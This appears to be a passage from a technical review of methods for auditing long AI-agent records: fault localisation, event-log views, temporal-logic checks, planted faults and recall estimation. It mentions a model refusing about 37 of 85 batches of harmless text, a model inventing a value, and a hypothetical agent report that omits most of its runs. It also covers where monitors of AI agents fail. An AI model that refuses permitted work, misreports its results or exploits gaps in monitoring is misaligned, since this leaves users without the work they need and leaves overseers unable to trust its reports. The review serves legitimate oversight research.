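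SearchAuditor, by Liang and colleagues, examines failed web searches, starting with three separate audits of the same run. The first follows no set procedure. The second lists the requirements in the user's question and traces each unsupported one back to the decision that assumed it was met. The third makes a minimal plan from the question, then follows the run until it departs from that plan. A final judge receives the three reports, an outline of every decision, and the original messages around each suspected step and the final answer. The judge must cite messages to support its verdict, and it may adopt a conclusion that only one report supports.

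All three audits and the judge also receive the whole trajectory, so this method mainly directs their attention rather than reducing what they read. It seems to help. With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor found the exact critical step in 44.9% of 1,243 runs, versus 39.0% for the next-best method. In a test on 300 runs, removing the outline and the passages around suspected steps lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.7%, even though the judge still had the full text. Replacing the judge with a vote lowered it to 44.3%.

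Liang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by restarting 213 failed runs by the agent Kimi-K2.6 from the suspected step, with SearchAuditor's advice added. Of these, 17.4% succeeded, compared with 5.6% when a generic hint to reconsider was inserted at the same step and 9.4% when the agent started again from scratch. Some reruns succeed by luck, so the comparison with the hint makes this better evidence than a rerun with the correction alone.

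In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduce DRIFT, which follows claims instead of steps. They designed it this way because research agents say many tentative things that do no harm unless the agent later treats them as settled. DRIFT first reads the trajectory and builds a ledger of where each claim first appears, where something first depends on it, and which later passages reuse it. It then looks for evidence and rates the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it marks the passages where the agent relied on a badly supported claim.

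They tested it on TELBench, a set of 1,000 trajectories that contain errors, each divided into about 12 passages. The auditor must identify every faulty passage. In the table, the first number is the F1 score for identifying faulty passages, and the second is the share of runs in which the auditor correctly identified the first faulty passage. Both are percentages.

| Model | Full trajectory in one prompt | Codex | Claude Code | DRIFT |
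|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 / 10.3 | 12.1 / 6.4 | 20.2 / 9.9 | 50.5 / 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 / 14.9 | 34.5 / 15.6 | 37.7 / 17.5 | 52.5 / 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 / 11.3 | 24.3 / 11.9 | 29.8 / 14.9 | 54.9 / 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 / 15.7 | 35.0 / 15.7 | 29.0 / 14.2 | 48.4 / 19.9 |

Giving a model the general tools of a coding agent made little consistent difference, and results were worse with DeepSeek. DRIFT raised F1 by 17 to 33 points over a single prompt. First-error accuracy rose by at most 13.4 points, although the abstract reports gains of up to 30 points in both measures. First-error accuracy stayed below 25% with every model, compared with about 8% for a random guess among 12 passages. On the 400 harder trajectories, it was between 7% and 12%.

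The claim ledger suits research records because it doesn't require a failed run. In the larger collection from which Wang and colleagues drew TELBench, 36.9% of the successful trajectories contained errors. For fault B, the relevant claim would be that the evaluation script tests on recordings the models haven't seen. An auditor looking for support for this claim would have a reason to check how the agent made the training files. But DRIFT reads everything before it builds its ledger, so it would face all the problems of long inputs again on a 600,000-token record.

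Existing tools can help teams audit many transcripts. In Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, a user describes a behaviour in plain language, and a model searches each transcript for it and cites the matching passages. Inspect Scout, which works with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, runs "scanners" over a collection of transcripts. A scanner can be a question for a model, a text pattern or a custom program, and users can compare its results with human labels. That comparison is worth making for every new question, because a scanner that reliably spots refusals may be poor at spotting leaks. When a scanner uses a model, the model still has to read the transcript, so very long transcripts remain hard to audit.

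### The searcher's own long context

Search results accumulate in an auditor's history. If the auditor makes 60 searches and each adds 3,000 tokens, the history reaches 180,000 tokens, nearly all of a 200,000-token window. If the program resends the history with every call, the model processes about 5.4 million tokens in total, nine times the length of the bird-sound record. The coding agent that Chen and colleagues studied used an average of 631,000 tokens over 23 rounds for each problem it solved, mostly to search for and view files.

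Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how agents behave as such a history grows. They ran four open-weight models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three sets of difficult search questions. The models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer and admitted they were unsure of it, well before the window was full. On BrowseComp, the hardest set, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended this way. The questions weren't simply too hard, because this also happened on ones that the same model answered correctly in most of its other attempts.

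These endings were more common in longer histories and, among histories of similar length, in those with a larger share of failed searches. Telling the model to keep going barely helped. GLM-4.7's rate of such endings on BrowseComp went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Shortening the history worked better. When Qwen3.5 could hand parts of the task to sub-agents that returned only their conclusions, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35.0% to 54.0%. GLM-4.7 gained most from summarizing its history each time the history reached 32,000 tokens, which raised its accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. Both methods more than doubled the number of tool calls, and 30% to 42% of runs ended without an answer, up from none.

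Xia and colleagues studied agents that search for an answer. A web agent usually reports when it has given up, but an auditor that gives up may report only that it found no faults, which looks the same as a clean result. An auditor should therefore also report which searches it made and which parts of the record it opened.

Raj and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, with tools for reading files, looked at about 20,000 tokens of distinct evidence per record in TRAIL before giving its first diagnosis, although the median record has 100,000. After three more prompts to keep searching, it had looked at about 24,000 tokens, and its F1 for error types, weighted by how common each type is, rose from 0.482 to 0.543. When the prompts only asked it to reconsider, it read 21,000 tokens and scored 0.488.

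They repeated this on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with prompts to search further, but only to 0.479 with prompts to reconsider. GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either kind of prompt, so its gain can't be attributed to the extra searching. On short records, where the first answer already drew on most of the evidence, further prompts often made the auditor abandon a correct answer.

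A prompt to continue helped here but not in the study by Xia and colleagues. This is probably because these auditors had stopped early, with a short history and most of a finite record unread, while the web agents had already run many failed searches. If so, an auditor should be prompted to continue when it has read little and restarted when it has read a lot, though neither study tests that rule directly.

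### Searching for the three faults

Suppose the bird-sound record is on disk and the auditor suspects that test data has influenced training. A good first step is to search all the code and logs for the name of the test file, test.csv. The search finds the split script that writes the file, the training code that falls back to it, and one line in the log of run 22. The auditor has now found fault A. It can search the other logs for the same message to confirm that only run 22 is affected, then open the part of the training script that decides when to stop. The results might total 2,000 tokens.

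The first search also gives a clue to fault B, because the evaluation script isn't among the files that mention test.csv, even though the report gives a test score. An auditor that notices this will open the evaluation script and see that it shuffles the recordings with seed 7. The auditor then searches for the name of the split script. The first match is step 40, where the seed is also 7, and an auditor that stops there will conclude that the test set is sound. If it reads every match, it will reach the edit and the second run of the script at step 210, and find the leak.

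*Grep* doesn't track which script produced a file or which setting a run used. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) argues more generally that keyword search treats code as unstructured text, so an agent has to rediscover calls and configuration links through repeated queries. For fault B, each query depends on noticing something in the previous result, so a single mistake ends the search.

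For fault C, a search for the command that starts training will quickly turn up a sixth run and prove the report wrong. Finding all 48 is harder, because one command may start ten runs in a loop and a restarted run may appear twice. If the search tool shows only the first 20 matches, the auditor may mistake 20 for the total. A search for final scores leaves out runs that crashed. The auditor can compare the counts from the two searches and investigate the differences, but it has to write a program that goes through all the logs to match every run with its score or its reason for stopping.

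## Computing a structured record before the model reads

An auditor that searches the record has to write a program to get a complete list of training runs. A team can write that program in advance and run it on every record, so the auditor starts with the list. The program reads every event and outputs a computed view that is short enough to load in full. The auditor reads the view first, then opens the original record wherever something in the view looks odd.

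### From events to a view

Pakhomov and Nijkamp built a parser that first converts a stored agent log into a ledger, a list of typed events such as user messages, tool calls and tool results. Each entry points back to its source in the log. The parser sets malformed lines aside and counts them, but keeps records whose type it doesn't recognise.

The program then goes through the ledger once, in order, and updates a running state after each event:

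Sₜ = F(Sₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Here eₜ is the t-th event, Sₜ is the state after it, and F is the update rule. Programmers call this operation a fold. It works like reconstructing a file from its edits, except that the state covers the whole run. The state can include the files the agent has touched, the tool calls still waiting for a result, and running counts and sums. The program then prints the parts a reader needs.

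This takes very little computing. On a single processor core, the parser turned 104 megabytes of logs into 16,737 events in 0.4 seconds. Token totals need more care because the logs repeat a message's token count on every record that belongs to the message. Adding up these counts would have overstated the input of one session by a factor of 3.49.

Some useful structure requires interpretation, so a fold can't compute it. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) use a program to parse the transcript and a model to group the parsed records into units of work and add links such as "this table supports that claim". They keep the two layers separate so that a reviewer can tell what the system recorded from what the model inferred. Fixed rules can sometimes replace the model. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses them to divide coding runs into phases, for example by classifying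 any edit that follows a failed test as debugging.

### A table of training runs

For fault C in the bird-sound record, where the report mentions 5 of 48 training runs, the fold can be very simple:

```
runs ← empty table
for each event in the record, in order
    if it starts training      add the run, or count a restart
    if it loads a data file    write the file's name in the run's row
    if it prints a score       replace the run's latest score
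    if it ends training        write "finished" or the error
    save the event's position beside whatever changed
print runs, then the totals
```

Four of the 48 rows might look like this:

| Run | Starts at step | Validation file loaded | Last score | Ending | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | val.csv | 0.642 | Finished | No |
| 2 | 226 | val.csv | – | Out of memory | No |
| 22 | 466 | test.csv | 0.913 | Finished | Yes |
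| 23 | 478 | val.csv | 0.803 | Finished | No |

Once every run has a row, the auditor can count the runs by counting the rows. Suppose the totals under the table show that 39 runs finished and 9 crashed, and that the 34 finished runs missing from the report all scored lower than the 5 in it. The auditor then knows that the report covers only a selection of the runs. To reach the same conclusion by reading the logs, the auditor would have to recall all 48 outcomes.

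The program needs a rule for what counts as one run. Counting commands or log files can give the wrong total because of loops and restarts. The folder where a run saves its model is often a better identifier. The program should also count what happened, not what the agent requested. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a launch script whose log listed 48 completed runs in a minute when none had taken place. The researchers discovered this from a separate ledger of events.

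Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into several such errors while developing their fold. One version kept only the newest value under each name, so thirty values became one. Another merged equal values from different files, and a third counted a value twice when the agent reopened a file. In a run table, the same mistakes would merge two runs with identical scores or count a restart as an extra run.

The table also exposes fault A, because run 22 is the only one that loaded test.csv for validation. This works only if the program takes the file name from the log. If it took the name from the configuration file, all 48 rows would show val.csv, hiding the fault.

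Fault B needs a second table that lists the script, seed and step for every data split. It would show seed 19 for the saved files and seed 7 for the test set that the evaluation script rebuilds. An auditor who suspected a leak could then have a program run both shuffles and count the recordings in both the training data and the rebuilt test set. The program would find about 1,600 out of 2,000.

### Reading a view instead of the raw log

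Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their view on twelve of their own agent sessions. They asked 70 questions of six kinds, such as which files the agent had touched, how many turns the session had, and what the last error was. A model answered them using either the view or the last 100,000 characters of the raw log.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 with the view and 0.48 with the raw log, and the view used about one-fourteenth as many input tokens. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 with the view, well above Sonnet 5's score with the raw log.

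This comparison gives the view a large advantage. The median session is 11 megabytes, so the model reading the raw log received less than 1% of it, too little to answer most of the questions. On the files the agent had touched, Sonnet scored 0.13 from the raw log and 1.0 from the view. But on the user's latest request, which is usually near the end, it scored 0.83 from the raw log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also designed the questions together with the view, which prints the relevant fields by name. They point out that their program could have answered nearly all the questions correctly without a model.

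They also tried a compact log of the whole session, cut to the same 100,000-character limit. Sonnet scored 0.25 lower with this log than with the view, so the raw log's missing beginning doesn't fully explain the view's advantage. They did not test a model that could search the full log, which an auditor without the view would probably use.

The result shows that a view of about 5,000 tokens can hold enough information to answer routine questions about a session of several million tokens, if the view's designers anticipated those questions. It is not evidence that a view helps an auditor find an unexpected fault.

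### Keeping a running total

Their second experiment tests the kind of accounting that fault C requires. An agent opens a chain of 120 files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and must report the sum of the numbers. It can't search the files. In one condition, the agent works from its last five steps and a view that includes the running total and is refreshed every five steps. In the others, it has its full history, with or without an instruction to write a short note at each step.

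| What the agent had | Correct runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| View and last five steps | 30 of 30 | $1.59 |
| Full history | 8 of 30 | $7.13 |
| Full history and an instruction to keep notes | 30 of 30 | $0.97 |

The costs are not directly comparable, because only the first and third conditions could reuse cached input at a lower price.

The agent with the full history had every number in its input, which reached only about 33,000 tokens. If it had the same, independent chance of handling each number correctly, a success rate of 8 in 30 would correspond to about 98.9% accuracy per number. A model can therefore be very accurate on single items and still usually get a total wrong. The agent ran with extended reasoning switched off, so it might fail less often in normal use.

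Earlier trials help explain what made the difference. An agent that retrieved the ten most relevant past steps succeeded in 0 of 10 runs, because the sum depends on all 120 numbers. When the researchers removed the totals from the view but left every number visible, the agent succeeded in 4 of 10 runs. A fifteen-line script that only kept the total succeeded in 10 of 10, at $0.67 per run. A team that needs one count can therefore write a small script. A full event ledger is more useful if auditors will ask many different questions.

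Nagarajan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in customer-service records. Given a list of tool calls extracted by fixed rules, the model scored an AUC of 0.963 (0.5 is guessing) on rules about single actions, but 0.496 on rules that involved counting orders or adding up payments. The low score may be because the list contained no totals, so the model had to work them out itself.

A correct total can still mislead a reader who doesn't know what it covers. With an earlier version of the view, the agent was correct in 25 of 30 runs. In the other five, the displayed total was right, but the agent added the latest number to it again. After the researchers added a line stating which files the total already included, the agent succeeded on all five. A run table should likewise state how many logs the program found, how many it could parse, and the last step it covers.

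The view stopped helping when the order of the numbers mattered. In this version of the task, the agent had to add the first number, subtract the second, add the third, and so on. The numbers 5, 3 and 4 give 6 in that order, but 3, 5 and 4 give 2. The view's total is 12 in both cases, so the agent can't use it to tell them apart. With 60 files, the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with the view and 6 of 10 with its full history, a difference that could be due to chance. With 120 files, it failed every run with either. It still succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with notes, because it could change what it wrote down to suit the task.

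The people who built the view also wrote all these tasks, and they developed the tasks and the view together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that no one has yet run the decisive test, which would try a finished system on tasks written by others.

### Views that point back to the source

Zhang and Agrawala designed their View-oriented Conversation Compiler for readers who want to move between an overview and the original text. It turns the log of a coding agent into three views:

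- The full view contains the whole conversation in readable form, with numbered lines.
- The user-interface view contains the messages and reduces each tool call to one line, such as the name of a file the agent read.
- The adaptive view contains only lines that match a search, labelled by whether they come from a message, the agent's reasoning, a tool call or a tool's result.

The program numbers the lines before it makes the two shorter views, so a pointer in either one refers to the correct lines in the full view. An auditor could see in the user-interface view that the agent edited the split script at step 210, then open the lines in the full view that contain the new seed.

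To test the views, Zhang and Agrawala had an agent attempt 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. A second model read the record of each attempt and added advice to a shared memory file. The agent then used this file on new tasks. The table gives the percentage of new tasks the agent completed when the second model had read either raw logs or views, and the average number of tokens the second model used per record.

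| Agent and reader | 168 tasks, raw logs | 168 tasks, views | 416 harder tasks, raw logs | 416 harder tasks, views | Tokens, raw logs | Tokens, views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 for both | 92.9 | 94.0 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 124,000 | 43,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both | 90.5 | 92.9 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 115,000 | 49,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, read by Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 53.5 | 54.7 | 131,000 | 71,000 |

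The views cut the reader's tokens by about half to two thirds. The gains in completed tasks are small, at 1.1 to 4.2 points, or two to seven of the 168 tasks. Readers did better with the views in all six comparisons, but these used only three pairs of memory files, and each file was tested once. The experiment also measures the quality of advice, which is only indirect evidence about finding faults. Still, starting from a shorter text did not hurt the readers' overall results, perhaps because they could always return to the full one.

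### Rules that span many steps

Some questions about a record concern the order of events, such as whether a training run read the test file before finishing. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) splits this work between a model and a program. The model labels each step with the simple facts that are true of it, and the program checks the labels against a rule.

They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For one training run, the rule could be

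¬read_test U finished

which means that the run must not read the test file until training has finished. After each step, the program works out what the rule still requires. If the step neither reads the test file nor ends training, the rule stays as it is. If training finishes, the program marks the rule as satisfied. If the run reads the test file first, the program reports a violation and the step where it occurred. Because the program carries the unfinished rule forward, it makes no difference whether the two events are 2 steps apart or 600.

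This would catch fault A if the labelling model recognised that the warning in run 22 means the script is reading the test file. Recognising that is much easier than judging whether anything in the record is wrong.

Alamdari and colleagues compared the method with models that judged the whole log themselves. The logs came from agents that had to follow rules, such as delivering one package before another, in three simulated settings (package delivery, cooking and a science laboratory). Even with a small labelling model, the method matched or beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, at finding violations. Giving the judging models the correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was combining events over time.

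A second experiment varied the distance between two events in artificial logs. On the simple rule that one event must eventually follow another, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and performed close to chance at longer gaps. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps but did worse on more complicated rules.

The first comparison somewhat favours the combined method. The researchers computed the official answers by running the method's own rule checker on perfect labels, so the method could lose points only through labelling errors. The judges worked from rules in ordinary English. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and could not write their own programs.

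The checker's verdicts are guaranteed to be right only if every label is correct. Labelling accuracy was about 98% or higher in the laboratory setting but only 77% to 79% in the delivery setting. At 98% accuracy per step, a model would mislabel about 18 of the 900 steps in the bird-sound record, and one wrong label can create a false violation or hide a real one.

If the record stores every action as a tool call with named arguments, a program can do the labelling too. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks the order and number of calls this way, and its rules can cover every item of a given kind. For fault C, such a rule would require every run in the table to appear in the report, and it would fail for 43 of them.

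Rules can also be too strict for real runs. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker for customer-support records caught every planted fault of four types but none of the other two types. A ninth rule, which required a fixed sequence of tools, caught all 50 faults of one missed type and flagged none of the fault-free scripted runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that the original checker had passed.

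### When every file agrees

A program can also check that each number in a report matches its source. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested this on 74 small packages of scientific results, each with a program, its input, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. The report gave the file and passage that each number came from. Dong made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies the report, results and log did not all agree, and in the other 25 the same false value appeared in all three.

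The source check flagged all 49 inconsistent copies but none of the 25 consistent fabrications or the original packages. A model auditor that read each package four times flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications. In 21 of those cases its reasoning was sound, usually because it had worked out the result from the code. In one case, it calculated that a value reported as 1,000 should be 1.

The model also flagged 12 of the 74 originals. Dong read these flags and found that 8 identified real defects in how the packages were made, such as a wrong unit label, while 4 were mistakes. The two methods therefore complement each other, at least on short items. Each reported result had at most ten numbers, and the model could check it by hand. Dong cautions that the study doesn't show whether this scales to larger material.

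The headline accuracy in the bird-sound record would pass the source check, because the number in the report matches the evaluation log and the log accurately records what the script printed. The check would miss Fault B because that fault is in what the script measured.

### What the designers left out

A computed view preserves only what its designers chose to record. The database-agent project kept a ledger of each rejected tool call and the reason for the rejection, but deliberately left out the arguments the model had supplied. For ten days of measurements, the researchers could see that a required field was missing but not where the model had put its value instead. They found out only after adding a temporary record of the arguments.

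Even a view meant to be complete involves such choices. Zhang and Agrawala's program discards API errors, system reminders and snapshots of file history before it produces the full view, which they describe as lossless. These add little to a conversation, but an auditor might need the snapshots to establish which version of a script the agent ran. A program makes the same omissions every time, unlike a summarizer, so someone can list them by reading its code.

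Free text is also hard to parse with fixed patterns. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp put the numbers in their chain task into ordinary sentences, their standard parser failed in all three runs. A pattern written for those sentences succeeded in all three, as did a small model that extracted the numbers for about two cents per run. A stronger model refused about 37 of 85 batches of harmless text and once invented a value. If a model extracts the values, a program should therefore check that each one appears in the source, although this won't reveal values the model missed.

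A program can catch some problems its designers did not anticipate if it reports any input it does not recognize. Kim and colleagues' parser lists unfamiliar rows instead of dropping them. For training logs, a program could also replace every number with a placeholder and count how many of the 48 logs contain each line. The warning in run 22 would appear in only one log, so it would be near the top of a list of rare lines even if nobody had thought to look for missing validation files. These counts would not reveal a mistake that all the runs share, such as an early misreading of the task, because the resulting lines would not be rare.

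## Estimating what an audit has missed

Any auditing method can overlook a fault and leave no sign of it. How far a clean result should reassure a reader therefore depends on the auditor's recall. Suppose one record in five contains a serious fault and the auditor flags 20% of sound records. If r is the auditor's recall, the chance that a record with a clean result is still faulty is

P(fault | clean) = 0.2(1 − r) / [0.2(1 − r) + 0.8 × 0.8]

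A clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 1.5% if the audit's recall is 95%, but only to 18% if its recall is 30%. Someone who doesn't know the recall can't tell which of these figures applies.

### Coverage statements

An auditor that finds nothing should therefore add a coverage statement, which lists what it read, in how much detail, and how often the same method has found known faults in similar records. For the bird-sound record, with made-up test results, it might be:

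> A program parsed all 900 steps and all 48 training logs. The auditor read every script and edit in full, a table of the runs, and the complete logs of 6 runs, but did not open the other 42 logs. On test records of similar length, this method found 27 of 30 substituted data files, 14 of 30 leaks between scripts, and 29 of 30 omissions from the report. It wrongly flagged 3 of 40 sound records.

A reader can see from this that a leak could easily have escaped, and so could anything visible only in the 42 unopened logs.

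AI companies face a similar problem when they use models to review transcripts of their own agents' work, and they test these monitors on constructed transcripts of harmful actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but not how many then pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor and the share of test transcripts that reach human review.

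A chunked audit likewise needs a recall figure for the whole system, because the aggregator can drop faults that the readers reported.

### Planting faults

To measure recall, a team can plant faults in records and count how many the auditor finds. A test based on the bird-sound record could use all three of its faults:

| Fault | How to plant it | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| A, wrong data file | Hide the validation file from one training run, so that the script loads the test file | Whether the run is early, in the middle or late |
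| B, leak between scripts | Change the seed and rerun the split script, but leave the old seed in the evaluation script | The distance between the edit and the evaluation script |
| C, omitted runs | Remove runs from the report but not from the record | How many runs, and whether their scores were worse |

The team should report recall separately for each type of fault, since an average can hide large differences between types. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a model reviewer with a single prompt found 11 of 27 planted defects. It caught 5 of 6 errors in naming reporting frameworks, but only 1 of 5 in generated code and 1 of 9 in style.

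An auditor's chance of finding an error also depends on where the error occurs in the run. Wang and colleagues found with TrajAudit that auditors located errors in the middle of a run at least twice as often as errors in the first fifth. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) places its numerical errors 40% to 70% of the way through a solution, so that a judge can't find them by checking only the first or last step. This is sensible, but a test with errors only in the middle would probably overstate how well an auditor finds early errors.

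For fault B, the number of links between symptom and cause may matter as much as the distance. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well agents trace problems in data to their causes, GPT-5 was correct 88% of the time when the cause was one link from the symptom and 67% when it was three links away. The weaker GPT-4o mini fell from 38% to 6%. In 60% of its wrong answers, it traced the problem in the right direction but stopped partway between symptom and cause.

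Superficial clues must not reveal a planted fault. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert wrong answers into written reasoning, then filtered out any altered text whose length had changed by more than 15% or that contained phrases such as "I made a mistake".

The fault also needs realistic consequences. If someone only adds a warning to the log of run 22, the later scores will still come from a sound run. Mohammadi changed one action in a simulated customer-support run and replayed the actions in the simulator, so that the simulator produced the resulting output. Some faults still left an extra clue, because the agent's reply gave the correct refund even though the simulator had paid out a different amount. Replaying fault A would mean training a model again, so a team would probably choose records of experiments that take little compute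 to rerun.

Each planted faulty record needs a sound copy as a control, because an auditor that flags everything has perfect recall. One small model in Mohammadi's test flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 sound ones.

The auditor also shouldn't know whether a record contains a fault. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested models on finding a sequence of words that met certain conditions in a list of about 128,000 tokens, and then on finding all such sequences. There was exactly one in both cases, but most models did much worse when asked for all of them. Telling an auditor that a record contains one fault probably makes its job easier in the same way.

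### Why not pad a short record?

The easiest way to vary a record's length is to plant a fault in a short record and add unrelated text. This keeps the fault the same, but the padded record may be easier or harder to audit than a naturally long one.

A planted fault may be easier to find because it stands out. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) argues that models can exploit the mismatch between a planted item and the unrelated text around it. The study also found that a model did worse as distractors became denser, even at a fixed length. In the maths test by Zhang and colleagues, MiMo-v2-Flash rarely solved a problem placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of solved problems. When the rest of the input was unrelated prose, it did 2 points better in the middle than at the end. A naturally long research record has more training logs and file versions that resemble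 the faulty one. It probably also has more minor errors, since Qi and colleagues found more of them in longer runs.

Padding can also add difficulty that a natural record doesn't have. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length with natural, padded and compressed histories. The agents did best with natural histories at every length. The result may not apply to auditors, which read records of tasks instead of carrying them out.

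Naturally short and long records differ in more than length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that all six methods for locating errors did worse on every group of longer runs than on the shortest group. But the best method's score rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group to 23.6% on the longest. The mix of tasks differed between groups.

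A better test would use versions of the same record at several lengths. The team could lengthen the record by having the agent carry out additional fault-free training runs, or shorten it by removing runs that nothing later depends on. A version of the bird-sound record with 12 runs instead of 48 would be about 150,000 tokens long if everything else shrank in proportion. Faults A and B could stay the same, but Fault C would change because there would be fewer runs to leave out.

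Some 2026 studies come close to this by holding the task or type of fault fixed:

- *WitnessGym* (2026) asked coding agents to write tests that expose a bug. In 400 cases, the bug was always a reversed condition. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the cases with short execution contexts and 52% of those with long ones. The bug type was fixed, but the programs could still differ in other ways.
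- *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) gave Codex with GPT-5.4 mini the same code-audit task, with the same 24 checks on its output, in contexts of different lengths. It passed in 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with 299,000 characters of relevant material. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.
- *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors lost up to 39 points of accuracy, while the other five held steady or improved. Nothing in their scores on short transcripts predicted which would fail.

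None of these studies plants a fault in a full research record. The last result suggests that a team can't assume another team's findings about length apply to its own auditor.

### What would a fair comparison cost?

A team should compare a complicated method with a simple one given the same budget. If that budget would cover eight plain readings, the team should compare the complicated method's findings with the combined findings of all eight.

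Most published costs are for smaller jobs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports $0.34 to $2.41 per scientific paper for the systems billed by use. Replacing a short prompt with structured instructions made Claude Code about five times as expensive and six times as slow. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), checking one benchmark task with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $0.60 on average, or $200 to $400 for 500 tasks.

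At the prices listed in that study, reading the 600,000-token bird-sound record once would cost $3.00, plus the cost of the answer. Eight separate readings would cost $24. If the provider stored the processed input after the first reading, the total would be $5.85: $3.75 for the first reading and $0.30 for each of the other seven. Methods that reread the same text may therefore be cheap even when they use many tokens.

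A full test would still be affordable. Three faults, three positions, three lengths and ten base records would give 270 faulty records and 30 sound ones. At lengths of 150,000, 300,000 and 600,000 tokens, reading all 300 records once would cost about $525 in total. Producing the records and checking the findings would probably cost much more.

### When the auditor finds every planted fault

Suppose the auditor finds all 30 faults in a test. If it misses each fault independently with probability m, its chance of missing none is (1 − m)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance is 5%:

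m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So a perfect score on 30 faults is still compatible with missing almost one in ten.

| Planted faults, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the 30 faults were ten each of three types, the bound for any one type would be 25.9%. The bounds are too low if the tests aren't independent, for example because many of the faults are in copies of one record.

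False alarm rates are uncertain in the same way. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 sound runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. This is higher than the 3.0% in the table because the interval is two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail. If 5% of runs were faulty and the true false alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

### Estimating from two readings

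Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many faults remain without planting any. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have long used it after code and design reviews. Suppose one reading of a record finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reading found half of the first reading's faults, so its recall is about 50%, and its 10 faults are about half of the total. In general,

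N = n₁n₂/m = 12 × 10/6 = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each reading and m is the number found by both. The two readings found 16 different faults between them, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a variant called the Chapman estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 24, and an overlap of 7 would give about 17. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable results require at least four inspectors.

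The estimate is too low if both readings are unable to detect some of the same faults. Suppose the record has 30 faults, and neither reading can detect 10 of them. If the readings independently find 60% and 50% of the other 20, they will on average find 12 and 10, with 6 in common. The estimate is again 20, but both readings have missed 14 faults. Two readings by the same model with the same instructions are likely to have this problem.

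False alarms usually make the estimate too high. Suppose the first reading produces 12 findings, the second produces 10, and 6 appear in both. The estimated total is then 12 × 10/6 = 20. If 2 of the second reading's findings are wrong and the first reading didn't make the same mistakes, the correct estimate is 12 × 8/6 = 16. The auditor should therefore check each finding before counting it.

Capture-recapture cannot estimate the number of missed faults when both readings find nothing, because the formula gives 0/0. In that case, the auditor needs planted faults to estimate its recall.

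### Reading the same code eight times

Dong used CrossAudit, a system in which a model from one company audits work by another company's model, to measure the benefit of rereading. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs for tasks whose reference solutions had a median length of six lines. The experiment used 110 defective programs, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 programs that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests. A program counted as flagged if the model reported a fault serious enough to block it in at least one reading.

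| Readings | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One, GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.7% | About 4.5% |
| Eight, GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% |
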